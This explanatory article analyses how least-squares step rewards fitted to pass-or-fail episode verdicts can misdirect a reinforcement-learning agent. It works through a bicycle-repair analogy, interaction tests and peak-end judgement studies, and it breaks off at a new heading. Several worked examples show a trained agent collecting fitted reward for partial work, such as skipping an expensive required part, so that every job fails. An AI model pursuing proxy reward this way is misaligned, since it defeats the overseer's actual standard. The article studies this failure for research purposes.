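# Distortions from fitting additive step rewards to verdicts on whole episodes

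## What does it mean to fit step rewards to a verdict on a whole episode?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. In the textbook version, the agent receives a number called a reward after every decision and learns to maximize the total. Outside games and simulators, there is often nobody to supply these rewards. People find it much easier to judge a finished result and give it one score.

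A common approach is to collect finished attempts, each with a single score, and use regression to assign a reward to every step so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its score. The agent then trains on those step rewards. This works well when the score is a sum of contributions from separate steps. Many scores are not sums, but the regression still produces step rewards for them.

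### A repair job and its inspector

Suppose an apprentice repairs bicycles, and a master mechanic inspects each one at the end and passes or fails it. The *state* is the situation the apprentice faces at a given moment, including which parts are off, which are worn, and what is left to do. An *action* is what the apprentice does next. The apprentice's *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, and it may involve chance. An *episode* is one complete job, from the bicycle's arrival to the inspection. The *verdict*, written Y, is the master's single score for the episode. Here Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though some overseers give marks on a longer scale. A language model that writes a long solution and gets one mark for it is in much the same position.

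The *return* of an episode is the sum of its step rewards. A *step record* is the reward model's input about one step, usually just the state and the action, without the *history* of everything that happened earlier in the job. The master's verdict is a single number for the whole job. It is not a return, because there are no step rewards to sum until somebody constructs them.

### Why verdicts are few and step rewards useful

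Each verdict requires a whole job and some of the master's time. Marks for every action would give more information per job, but people are seldom able or willing to provide them. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car. A person asked to score every moment of a drive may refuse, or may take too long for the scores to be useful. Their other example is a software interface with several stages, whose users may grow impatient and judge it more harshly the more often they are asked for their opinion.

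For some tasks, it is hard to say what reward a single action should get. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that folds clothes, where anyone can check the finished pile but a useful signal for each movement is difficult to design. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about scrambling eggs. When the data has already been collected, it is too late to ask for step rewards, and many datasets contain only an outcome, such as whether a proof was acceptable or a patient recovered, according to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026).

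An agent can train on the verdicts directly, but it learns slowly. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the score that followed it. If the only score is the verdict, every action in the episode gets the same push. When an apprentice trues a wheel perfectly but installs the brakes badly, he fails the inspection, and the update discourages the wheel work as much as the brake work. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a problem of high variance, because the algorithm needs a huge number of episodes to detect the slight influence of one action on the final score. With step rewards, the update for an action can leave out the rewards earned before it, which the action could not have affected, and this removes much of the noise.

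The gain can be large. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, tested it on Catch, a simple game in which the agent slides a paddle to catch falling balls, 20 to an episode. They withheld all points until the last step. A standard agent was averaging 13 catches after 200 million steps. They also tested the same agent with an added model that uses a form of linear regression to estimate how much each past state contributed to later reward. This agent caught all 20 balls after 60 million steps, and the model's estimates spiked when the paddle met the ball. The model is closely related to the fit described below, and Catch suits it perfectly because the final score is just the number of balls caught.

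Designers could instead write the step rewards by hand, but agents tend to find shortcuts that score well on a handmade reward and miss its purpose, as Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. Rewards that come from the overseer's own verdicts look safer.

### The additive fit

Suppose there are n judged episodes. Episode i has the verdict Yᵢ and the step records xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂, and so on up to its last step. The *additive fit* is the function r, from step records to numbers, that minimises

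(1/n) Σᵢ ( Yᵢ − [ r(xᵢ₁) + r(xᵢ₂) + … ] )²

Fitting step rewards to verdicts means choosing r to minimize the average squared difference, over the judged episodes, between the sum of an episode's step rewards and its verdict. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on a loss of this form, optionally letting each reward depend on a longer stretch of the episode. Both Ren and colleagues and Ren and Xie give the version with one state and one action per step. Least squares is the standard way to divide a verdict among steps, but there are others, such as giving each step record the average verdict of the episodes it occurred in.

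The *fitted reward* is the function that the fitting produces. An episode's *residual* is its verdict minus the sum of its fitted rewards. The *credit* of an action is how much more fitted reward it earns than its alternative at the same step. Credit guides the agent's choices, because the agent chooses between actions. The *data-collecting policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the judged episodes.

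A small case shows the method at its best. On each job, the apprentice does the brakes and then the gears, each either carefully or quickly. This time the master gives marks, privately counting 6 for careful brakes, 2 for quick brakes, 3 for careful gears and 1 for quick gears, and announces only the total.

| Brakes | Gears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 9 |
| careful | quick | 7 |
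| quick | careful | 5 |
| quick | quick | 3 |

The fit has four unknowns, one for each way of doing each task. The top two rows differ only in the gears, so the reward for careful gear work must be 2 higher than for quick gear work, and the bottom two rows give the same difference. The first and third rows differ only in the brakes, so the reward for careful brake work must be 4 higher than for quick brake work, and the second and fourth rows also give this difference. Both differences match the master's private marks (3 − 1 for the gears and 6 − 2 for the brakes), and every residual is zero. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will do both tasks carefully, as the master wants.

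The totals don't determine the separate levels of the brake and gear values. Values of 5 and 1 for the brakes and 4 and 2 for the gears fit all four totals as well as the true values do, because subtracting one mark from each brake value and adding one to each gear value leaves every sum unchanged. This is harmless here because every job contains exactly one brake step and one gear step, so the shift cannot change which policy comes out best.

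When the verdict is a sum and the records vary enough to separate the steps, the credit does not depend on who collected the data. If the apprentice had never rushed both tasks, the last row would be missing, but the remaining three verdicts would still fix both credits, and the fitted rewards would correctly predict a 3 for the unseen job. The same rewards would also have zero error however often each kind of job occurred, even if nine jobs in ten were careful throughout.

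Errors in the marking do no lasting damage either, because they average out over more jobs. Suppose the master mistakenly gives the first job a 10. With one job of each kind, the least-squares credit for brakes is the average verdict with careful brakes minus the average with quick ones, 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, and the credit for gears is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Both credits are half a mark too high. The fitted sums are 9.75, 7.25, 5.25 and 2.75, each a quarter of a mark from the verdict.

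### What Efroni, Merlis and Mannor proved

Efroni and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps (the *horizon*). Each state-action pair has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. At the end of an episode, the learner observes the states it visited, the actions it took, and the sum of the rewards, but not the reward for any single step.

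The regression works on visit counts. For each episode the learner writes down how many times each state-action pair occurred, and each episode then supplies one noisy linear equation: the counts times the unknown rewards equal the observed sum. A courier's trips follow the same pattern, with minutes in place of rewards. If two motorway legs and one town leg take 50 minutes, and one motorway leg and two town legs take 70, then a motorway leg takes 10 minutes and a town leg 30. In general, with the counts of all past episodes as the rows of a matrix D and the observed sums in a vector V, the estimate is

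r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV

where the small positive number λ keeps the solution unique when the counts alone would leave some rewards open, as they did for the brakes and gears. The counts are those of the actual episodes and not the ones a model of the environment would predict. A learner that does not yet know how the environment responds to its actions can therefore still estimate the rewards without distortion.

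The learner must also decide how to behave while its estimates are poor. One of the algorithms adds random noise to the estimated rewards, more where the data are thin, and follows the policy that would be best if the noisy values were true. This leads it to explore where it has little data. Efroni and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy in use, added up over all K episodes. When the learner must also discover how the environment works, their bound on the regret is of order S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√K, ignoring logarithms and assuming that S times A is at least H. Because the bound grows with √K, running four times as many episodes only about doubles it, so the bound on the average regret per episode about halves and keeps shrinking towards zero as K grows.

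Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, tightened the bound to √(SAH³K), again up to logarithms, which is close to the best possible once K is large. Du and colleagues found that cutting each episode into segments and revealing a subtotal for each hardly helps, as long as the feedback is a sum. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same in large environments whose states and actions share a limited set of features.

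Ren and Xie get a somewhat worse result for learning from a fixed dataset, where having one label per episode instead of a reward at every step introduces an extra factor of H that no algorithm can avoid. The results probably differ because Ren and Xie allow noisier labels. Their label can be any value between 0 and H that is correct on average, while Du and colleagues' label is only as noisy as the sum of independent errors at each step.

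These results depend heavily on the record of visits. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, studied a learner that sees only the episode's total reward, not what it visited. They proved that worst-case regret must then include a factor of A^{H/2}, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With two actions and twenty steps, that factor is 1,024.

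### Where the assumption comes from

Efroni and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each state-action pair has a real reward and that the observed score is the sum of those rewards plus noise. Chatterji and colleagues single out this assumption as the difference between that work and their own, in which the learner receives a yes or no at the end and the probability of a yes can be an S-shaped function of a sum. Even with this modest change, the best policy may have to take the history into account, not just the current state. Efroni and colleagues expected their approach to extend to scores of this kind, but left it to future work.

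The additive assumption is attractive partly because it leaves fewer numbers to learn. A task with ten steps and two options at each has 1,024 possible episodes, and a verdict with no structure could be different for every one of them. An additive verdict needs at most twenty numbers. Ren and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a learner would have to try every possible episode to recover an arbitrary verdict. They justify the sum with scores such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes, and the number of products a factory makes in a given period. These are good examples because the total for an episode is, by definition, the sum over its steps.

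A pass from the master mechanic is not a sum of rewards for individual steps. Ren and colleagues write their additive assumption with an approximation sign, and least-squares regression will find the closest sum to any verdict, however poor the match. When the match is poor, three distortions can follow. First, the credit for an action depends on the policy that collected the data, so two apprentices with the same master can end up with different step rewards for the same work. Second, an agent can collect fitted reward for parts of a job it never finishes, even though the master would fail the job. Third, the policy that earns the most fitted reward may not be the one that earns the best verdicts.

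## Which verdicts cannot be written as a sum of step rewards?

A verdict is a sum of step rewards when each step adds the same amount whatever happens at the other steps. In the marking example, careful brake work earned 4 marks more than quick brake work, whether the apprentice did the gears carefully or quickly. Pass-or-fail verdicts rarely meet this condition. If the master passes a bicycle only when both the brakes and the gears are right, careful brake work can change the verdict only on jobs where the gears are right.

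### The interaction test

Take an episode with two steps and two choices at each step, numbered 1 and 0. Write Y(1,0) for the verdict when the apprentice makes choice 1 at the first step and choice 0 at the second. The *interaction* is

I = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

This is the gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 at the first step when the second choice is 1, minus the same gain when the second choice is 0. If the verdict is a sum of two step rewards, each reward appears in the formula once with a plus and once with a minus, so I is 0. Conversely, when I is 0, the rewards r₁(a) = Y(a,0) and r₂(b) = Y(0,b) − Y(0,0) reproduce all four verdicts exactly.

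| Verdict | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The master's marks | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both parts required | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The choices must match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One success is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second row is a *conjunctive verdict*, which is 1 only if the apprentice did every required part. The third is a *matching verdict*, which is 1 only if two choices made at different steps agree. For example, a chain and sprockets pass if both are ten-speed or both are eleven-speed, and fail if they are mixed.

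The interaction also sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. Step rewards contribute nothing to I, whatever their values, so the four residuals, combined with the same plus and minus signs, must add up to I. At least one residual must then be at least a quarter the size of I. For the conjunctive verdict, this means some job is off by at least 0.25. For the matching verdict, some job is off by at least 0.5, so the worst error is no smaller than it would be if every prediction were one half.

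In longer episodes, the verdict can be written as a sum of step rewards if the interaction is 0 for every pair of steps and every pair of choices at those steps, with the rest of the episode held fixed. A single non-zero interaction rules this out.

### What the step record leaves out

The test assumes that the record of each step shows only the choice made there. If the record of the gear step also shows how the apprentice did the brakes, the conjunctive verdict can be written as a sum. The brake step always gets a reward of 0, and the gear step gets 1 if both jobs were careful and 0 otherwise.

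The same trick works for any verdict if each record holds the full history. The reward is Y at the last step and 0 before it, so every residual is zero. But the agent still receives only a single number at the end of the episode. Full histories also rarely repeat, so a model has little to learn from. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards based on unrestricted history are a reasonable target for learning.

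The trouble starts when the record leaves out history that the overseer used. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe the missing part as a hidden state h, which changes as the episode goes on:

Y = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the visible state, a is the action, and δ is the rule that updates the hidden state h after each step. The hidden state can be a fact about the world that the overseer noticed but the record omits, or something in the overseer's mind, such as a bad mood after an early mistake. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent moves around a map and the record shows only its position. Each step in a treasure zone loses a point during the first half of the episode and earns a point during the second half. The same recorded position therefore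 has two true rewards, but a model given only positions must assign it a single reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody has asked for it. If the state does not show whether an order is waiting, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. Adding a state variable for whether an order is waiting fixes the problem.

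Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove worked out a general version of this remedy. In a 1996 paper, they argued that many natural goals concern a sequence of events, such as answering a request or keeping a system in good order. They wrote such goals in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "previously" and "always in the past", and gave a method for converting the problem into an ordinary one. Their 1997 follow-up, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, did the conversion by adding yes-or-no variables to the state.

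Suppose the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal within three steps of a request. The new variables record whether a request came one, two or three steps ago. Each can be updated from the step before, because a request that was one step old is now two steps old. The reward and the best policy then depend only on the enlarged state. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves a similar result for a more recent kind of specification, in which a small program monitors the episode and the state includes that program's memory.

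All of these conversions start from a written rule for the reward. An overseer who supplies only verdicts has not said which parts of the history matter, so nobody knows in advance which variables to add.

### Parts, order, agreement and extremes

Conjunctive verdicts, which require every part to succeed, are probably the most common kind that fails the test. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that crashes on startup is useless however good the rest of it is. Likewise, in another of Early and colleagues' tasks, the treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key from a second zone, and the record doesn't show whether it has the key.

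When steps depend on each other like this, even a judge that scores one step at a time has to look at the others. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) describes a model that scored an agent's actions as it was shown more of what came next. In one episode, the agent opened a microwave and later heated a mug in it. Opening the door scored 0.18 when the judge was shown only the immediate result, and 0.76 when it was shown the whole episode. Across episodes, an action moved an average of 3.3 places in the judge's ranking once the rest became visible. Some of that movement may reflect the judge having more information, but opening the microwave had no value apart from the heating.

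An *order-dependent verdict* changes when the agent takes the same steps in a different order. The apprentice should grease the pedal threads before screwing the pedals in. If each record contains only the action, both orders produce the same two records and so must have the same sum of rewards, although one order passes and the other fails. Adding the step number to each record distinguishes the two orders. But if the apprentice can do either task at either step, the verdict becomes conjunctive, because a pass requires grease at the first step and pedals at the second, and the interaction is 1.

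Matching verdicts arise wherever several conventions are acceptable but a mixture is not. For example, an engineering calculation can use metres or feet throughout. Neither unit is better at any single step, so the verdict depends only on whether all the steps use the same one.

Some overseers judge an episode by its extremes. If each step is either good (1) or bad (0), a verdict equal to the worst step has an interaction of 1, like a conjunctive verdict, and a verdict equal to the best step has an interaction of −1. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) built several verdicts of this type from hidden step rewards. One is a smoothed maximum, and another squares the total, which gives an interaction of 2 for these values. A third sums the squares of the step rewards. It emphasizes large rewards but still passes the test, because the squares are themselves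 step rewards. Unequal weights are harmless if each step's weight does not depend on the other steps.

### How people judge a whole experience

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) proposed that people judge a past experience by averaging a few remembered "snapshots" and largely ignore how long it lasted. On an additive view, by contrast, nine painful injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the last two. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students pleasant and unpleasant film clips, some in versions about three times as long as others. Length had little effect on the students' overall ratings beyond its effect on how they felt while watching.

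*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) summarises the study closest to an overseer's position, an earlier one by Varey and Kahneman. Participants read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged the whole episode. They considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. A simple combination of the worst and last ratings, known as the *peak-end rule*, accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgements, and duration added only 3%.

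A judgement that averages the highest and last ratings fails the interaction test. After a single rating of 8, adding a 4 lowers the average from 8 to 6. After a single rating of 2, adding the same 4 raises it from 2 to 4. The interaction is 6 − 8 − 4 + 2 = −4, so no fixed value for a 4 fits both cases.

Kahneman and colleagues also tested whether people would choose more pain on this basis. In one trial, 32 students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order varied between students. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Of the 21 who had reported a clear drop in discomfort at the end, 17 chose it, and the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a second run without the moment-by-moment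 ratings, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

A medical trial found a smaller effect. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one that ended more gently, with the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes before removal. Patients given the gentler ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 on a ten-point scale, against 4.9 for the others. But average pain during the procedure predicted the patients' ratings better (a correlation of 0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) did. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from this literature and also found that the average predicted well. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgements, about as strongly as the plain average did, and duration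 had almost no effect.

An additive fit can fail whether the overseer averages or follows the peak-end rule. An average can be written as a sum of step rewards only if all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, adding a step rated 4 lowers a score of 8 and raises a score of 2 under either rule. If all episodes are equally long and the overseer does average, the additive fit is safe.

Most of this evidence is about people's own pain or pleasure, and an inspector with a checklist may judge quite differently. However, Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors and nurses also went by the worst and final moments when they rated patients' discomfort after an earlier set of colonoscopies. They also report that these doctors and nurses ignored how long the procedures lasted, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

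*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) models human judgement as additive, so its experimenters looped their videos and set no time limit, hoping that people would weigh all parts more evenly. *Alignment in Time* (2026) applies the peak-end rule to language-model agents and suggests that giving every step equal attention may not produce the agent that users find most reliable.

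### What rewards without history can express

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, usually its state and action. Abel and colleagues asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of episodes. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

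One example is the verdict that an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. The state is the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) better than all the others.

Their other main example swaps the labels of the matching verdict. There are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Together, they collect the same four step rewards as the two unacceptable policies, paired differently, so the two pairs have the same total value. Neither unacceptable policy can exceed the maximum, so both must reach it, and the reward does not separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

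Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment and the task.

Bowling and colleagues later gave an exact condition, which Abel and Ho (2026) summarise in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Under certain assumptions about how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes, a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time. The preferences of an overseer who wants the highest average verdict already satisfy the first four. Without discounting, the fifth requires a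 step to change an episode's value by the same amount whatever follows it, which is the interaction test in another form.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies three large families of tasks. In the first, the agent has several objectives, each with its own reward. The paper proves that a single Markov reward can rank policies correctly only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives' expected returns. This rules out judging a policy by whichever objective it does worst on. For example, an apprentice judged on the weaker of speed and quality should work on whichever is behind, which depends on how the work has gone so far.

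The second family involves risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The average square root is 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble. If two steps can each earn 0 or 1, the square root of the total has an interaction of √2 − 2, or about −0.59. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, is at least 0.5, a second Markov reward can preserve the ranking of all conceivable episodes only by rescaling and shifting the original return, so it cannot flatten the return.

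Environments shaped like a tree, in which each state can be reached by only one path, are an exception. In these, the total can be transformed in any way, because the state reveals the whole history, so a reward at the end can depend on all of it.

The third family depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, the agent may be told that it should always be able to return to its starting state. In any given environment, a Markov reward can rank policies correctly for such a task, but building that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what the agent could do.

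### When a good reward exists and the regression misses it

These limits mostly disappear if the overseer only needs one particular policy to come out best. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in a given state. The reward can be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. They ask for a correct ranking of all policies because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one.

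Under the conjunctive verdict, the master passes a job only if both the brakes and the gears are done carefully. A reward of 1 for each careful step correctly ranks the fully careful job highest, but the four possible jobs total 2, 1, 1 and 0, while the master fails the last three alike. An apprentice who learns to do only the brakes carefully gets half the maximum reward and never passes. Other step rewards cannot fix this, because the three failing jobs tie only if careful and quick work get the same reward at both steps, and then the passing job ties with them too.

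With the matching verdict, a reward of 1 for a ten-speed chain and 1 for ten-speed sprockets leads the apprentice to pass every inspection, but it predicts the verdict poorly. Its totals for the four possible jobs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, while the verdicts are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so its mean squared error is 1 when all four jobs are equally common. Predicting one half every time has an error of only 0.25. This constant prediction is the least squares fit, and it gives no credit for either size.

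No reward can help when the state lacks information that the right choice depends on. Suppose the customer picks the chain, and the apprentice has to choose the sprockets without seeing which chain it was. Any policy based on that state can only guess. Adding the chain size to the state lets the apprentice choose correctly, and adding it to the step record lets a step reward favor the correct choice.

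## How is credit divided when every part is required?

No sum of step rewards exactly reproduces a verdict that requires every part, but the closest sum is easy to work out by hand. The credit it gives each part depends on how often the data-collecting policy did the other parts.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, includes a stage on instructions with several constraints, such as a length limit, a template and required keywords. A small program checks each constraint, and the model gets a positive reward only if its answer meets all of them.

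### Two parts

For the job that needs both brakes and gears, let a₁ be 1 if the apprentice did the brakes carefully and 0 if not, and define a₂ the same way for the gears, so Y = a₁a₂. The apprentice is careful with the brakes on a fraction p of jobs and, independently, with the gears on a fraction q.

Among the jobs with careful brakes, a fraction q pass, because they pass whenever the gears are careful too. Among the jobs with quick brakes, none pass. The difference, q, is the credit for careful brake work, and the same reasoning gives a credit of p for careful gear work. The fitted sum must also have the same average as the verdict, which is pq. The two credits alone would average 2pq, so the fit needs a constant of −pq:

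fitted sum = q·a₁ + p·a₂ − pq

As in the marking example, it makes no difference which step's reward includes the constant.

To confirm that this is the least-squares answer, write the verdict as

a₁a₂ = [q·a₁ + p·a₂ − pq] + (a₁ − p)(a₂ − q)

The last term is the residual. Because the parts are independent, it averages zero over the jobs with careful brake work and over the jobs with quick brake work. The same holds for the gears, so no change to either step's rewards can reduce the squared error.

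| Careful parts | Verdict | Fitted sum, p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.5 | p = q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| one | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| neither | 0 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.81 |

When both rates are 0.5, every prediction is off by 0.25, and no additive fit to this verdict can have a smaller maximum error. The master gives 0 both to a job with one careful part and to a job with none, but their fitted sums differ by 0.5. An agent trained on these rewards earns that 0.5 for careful brake work even if it then rushes the gears and fails the inspection.

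The figure of 0.5 is correct only as an average. Careful brake work was worth a full point on the half of the apprentice's jobs where the gear work was also careful, and nothing on the other half.

The credit for brakes depends only on how often the apprentice is careful with the gears. Suppose one apprentice is careful with the brakes on 90% of jobs and with the gears on 10%. The fit gives a credit of 0.1 for brakes and 0.9 for gears. A second apprentice has the opposite habits, so the fit reverses the two credits. Careful brake work then gets nine times as much credit for the second apprentice as for the first, even though the same master judges both by the same standard.

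This division makes some sense because the first apprentice usually fails on the gears, so better gear work is the quickest way to raise the pass rate. If the rate of careful gear work rises by one percentage point, the pass rate rises by 0.9 of a point, which matches the credit for that work. But the credit measures only the effect of a small change in one habit while the other stays the same, and an agent that trains on the rewards can change all its habits at once.

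More data would not eliminate the difference between the two apprentices' credits. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) showed that the slopes of a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true average response is not linear. Two studies of the same variables can therefore get different slopes without either making a mistake. They also showed that when the response is not linear, the slopes vary from sample to sample even without noise. Two batches of jobs by the same apprentice, judged by a perfectly consistent master, will usually give slightly different credits.

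The derivation requires the parts to be independent in the data. If the apprentice always did both parts carefully or neither, for example, the fit would be perfect but the split of credit between them would be arbitrary.

### Why the fit looks best when the apprentice is good

With n required parts, the credit for a part is the product of the other parts' success rates. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived a general formula that includes this case. If every part has the same success rate p, each part's credit is pⁿ⁻¹ and the constant term is −(n − 1)pⁿ.

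A standard way to judge a regression is the share of the variance in the outcome that it explains. Here each part contributes a variance of p²ⁿ⁻²·p(1 − p) to the fitted sum, and the verdict itself has a variance of pⁿ(1 − pⁿ). Adding up the n parts and dividing gives

share explained = n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − pⁿ)

For a bicycle with ten required parts, the results are:

| Success rate per part | Credit per part | Fitted sum, all ten done | Fitted sum, none done | Variance explained |
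|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.011 | −0.009 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.736 | −3.14 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.996 | −8.14 | 96% |

The formula's numerator is the probability that a job misses exactly one part, and its denominator is the probability that the job fails. The share of variance explained is therefore the share of failed jobs that miss exactly one part.

An additive fit works well if every job is either complete or missing one part, because it can predict about 1 for a complete job and subtract about 1 for the missing part. If a second part is missing, the fit subtracts the same amount again, even though the verdict is already 0 and can't go lower. A good apprentice rarely misses two parts, so this error rarely appears in the data. At a success rate of 0.99, the fitted sum is 0.08 for a job with one part missing, close to the true verdict of 0. It is −0.83 with two parts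 missing and −8.14 for an untouched bicycle.

Buja and colleagues describe the same effect in ordinary regression. A straight line fits a curve well over a narrow range, so a wrong model can look right if the data cover only a small part of the possible inputs. A good apprentice's jobs also cover a narrow range, so the high score is weak evidence about half-finished jobs, which an agent may produce in large numbers once it starts looking for the easiest way to earn fitted reward.

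The raw error is even less informative. With two parts, the mean squared error is 0.0081 whether each part's success rate is 0.1 or 0.9, but the fit explains 18% of the variance in the first case and 95% in the second. The error is small in the first case only because almost every verdict is 0.

### Five parts, one of them expensive

This need not produce a bad policy if the agent incurs no penalty for the work. Every credit is positive, so the agent collects the most fitted reward by doing every part, and the bicycle passes. Problems arise when doing the parts carries a penalty.

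Suppose a bicycle repair has five parts, and the master mechanic passes it only if all five are done correctly. A pass is worth 1. Four parts are quick adjustments that each take time and materials worth 0.1, and the fifth is a wheel rebuild that takes 0.5. The full job takes 0.9, so finishing it nets 0.1. Doing nothing nets 0. Doing only the four adjustments nets −0.4, because they take 0.4 and the bicycle still fails.

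The costs are known, so only the verdict needs a regression. Fitting the two together would give the same answer, because the costs are already a sum over steps. The agent does a part if its credit, the reward fitted to it, is larger than its cost. The apprentice who supplied the data did each part independently with the same probability p, so every part has a credit of p⁴.

| Success rate in the data | Credit per part | What the trained agent does | True net result |
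|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | nothing | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4096 | the four adjustments, but not the wheel | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | all five parts | +0.1 |

At 0.5, the credit is less than the cost of even a cheap part. At 0.8, it is four times the cost of the adjustments but less than the cost of the wheel. It covers everything only at 0.9. The three rows differ only in who did the jobs that the master judged. The master's standard, the costs and the value of a pass are the same in all three, and the agent has unlimited data and optimizes perfectly.

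The agent follows the worst of the three policies, doing the four adjustments and skipping the wheel, whenever p⁴ is between 0.1 and 0.5, or a success rate of about 56% to 84%. At a success rate of 80%, the fitted model gives the four adjustments alone a reward, after costs, 1.24 higher than doing nothing, while the complete job's is only 1.15 higher.

Training can make performance worse. The apprentice with a success rate of 0.8 passes about a third of the time and has an average net result of −0.39. The agent trained on that apprentice's jobs never passes, and its net result is −0.40.

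The pass rate is an unreliable guide to which apprentice's data to use. An apprentice who does each adjustment 90% of the time but rebuilds the wheel only 30% of the time passes about 20% of jobs, compared with 33% for the one above. The credit for the wheel is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which is high because the other parts were usually done. The credit for each adjustment is 0.9³ × 0.3, or 0.22. Both are above cost, so the trained agent finishes the job.

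A shortage of time has the same effect as a cost. Suppose the apprentice has two bicycles to repair, each needing work only on its brakes and gears, and the verdict is the number of bicycles that pass. In the data, the apprentice had time for all four tasks and did the brakes carefully 90% of the time and the gears 50% of the time. The fit then gives careful brake work a credit of 0.5 and careful gear work a credit of 0.9. The trained agent has time for only two careful tasks. It can earn 1.4 by finishing one bicycle or 1.8 by doing the gears on both, so it does the gears on both and neither bicycle passes.

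Some practical versions of the fit shrink the credits further. Ren and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation because it predicts the verdict from a random subset of an episode's steps. They proved that this adds a penalty on differences between the rewards within an episode. If only one step is sampled, the fitted reward for a step record is the average verdict of the episodes that contain it, divided by the number of steps. With five parts and a success rate of 0.9, that reduces the credit from 0.66 to 0.13, so the agent would again do the four adjustments and leave the wheel.

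### A committee where everyone has a veto

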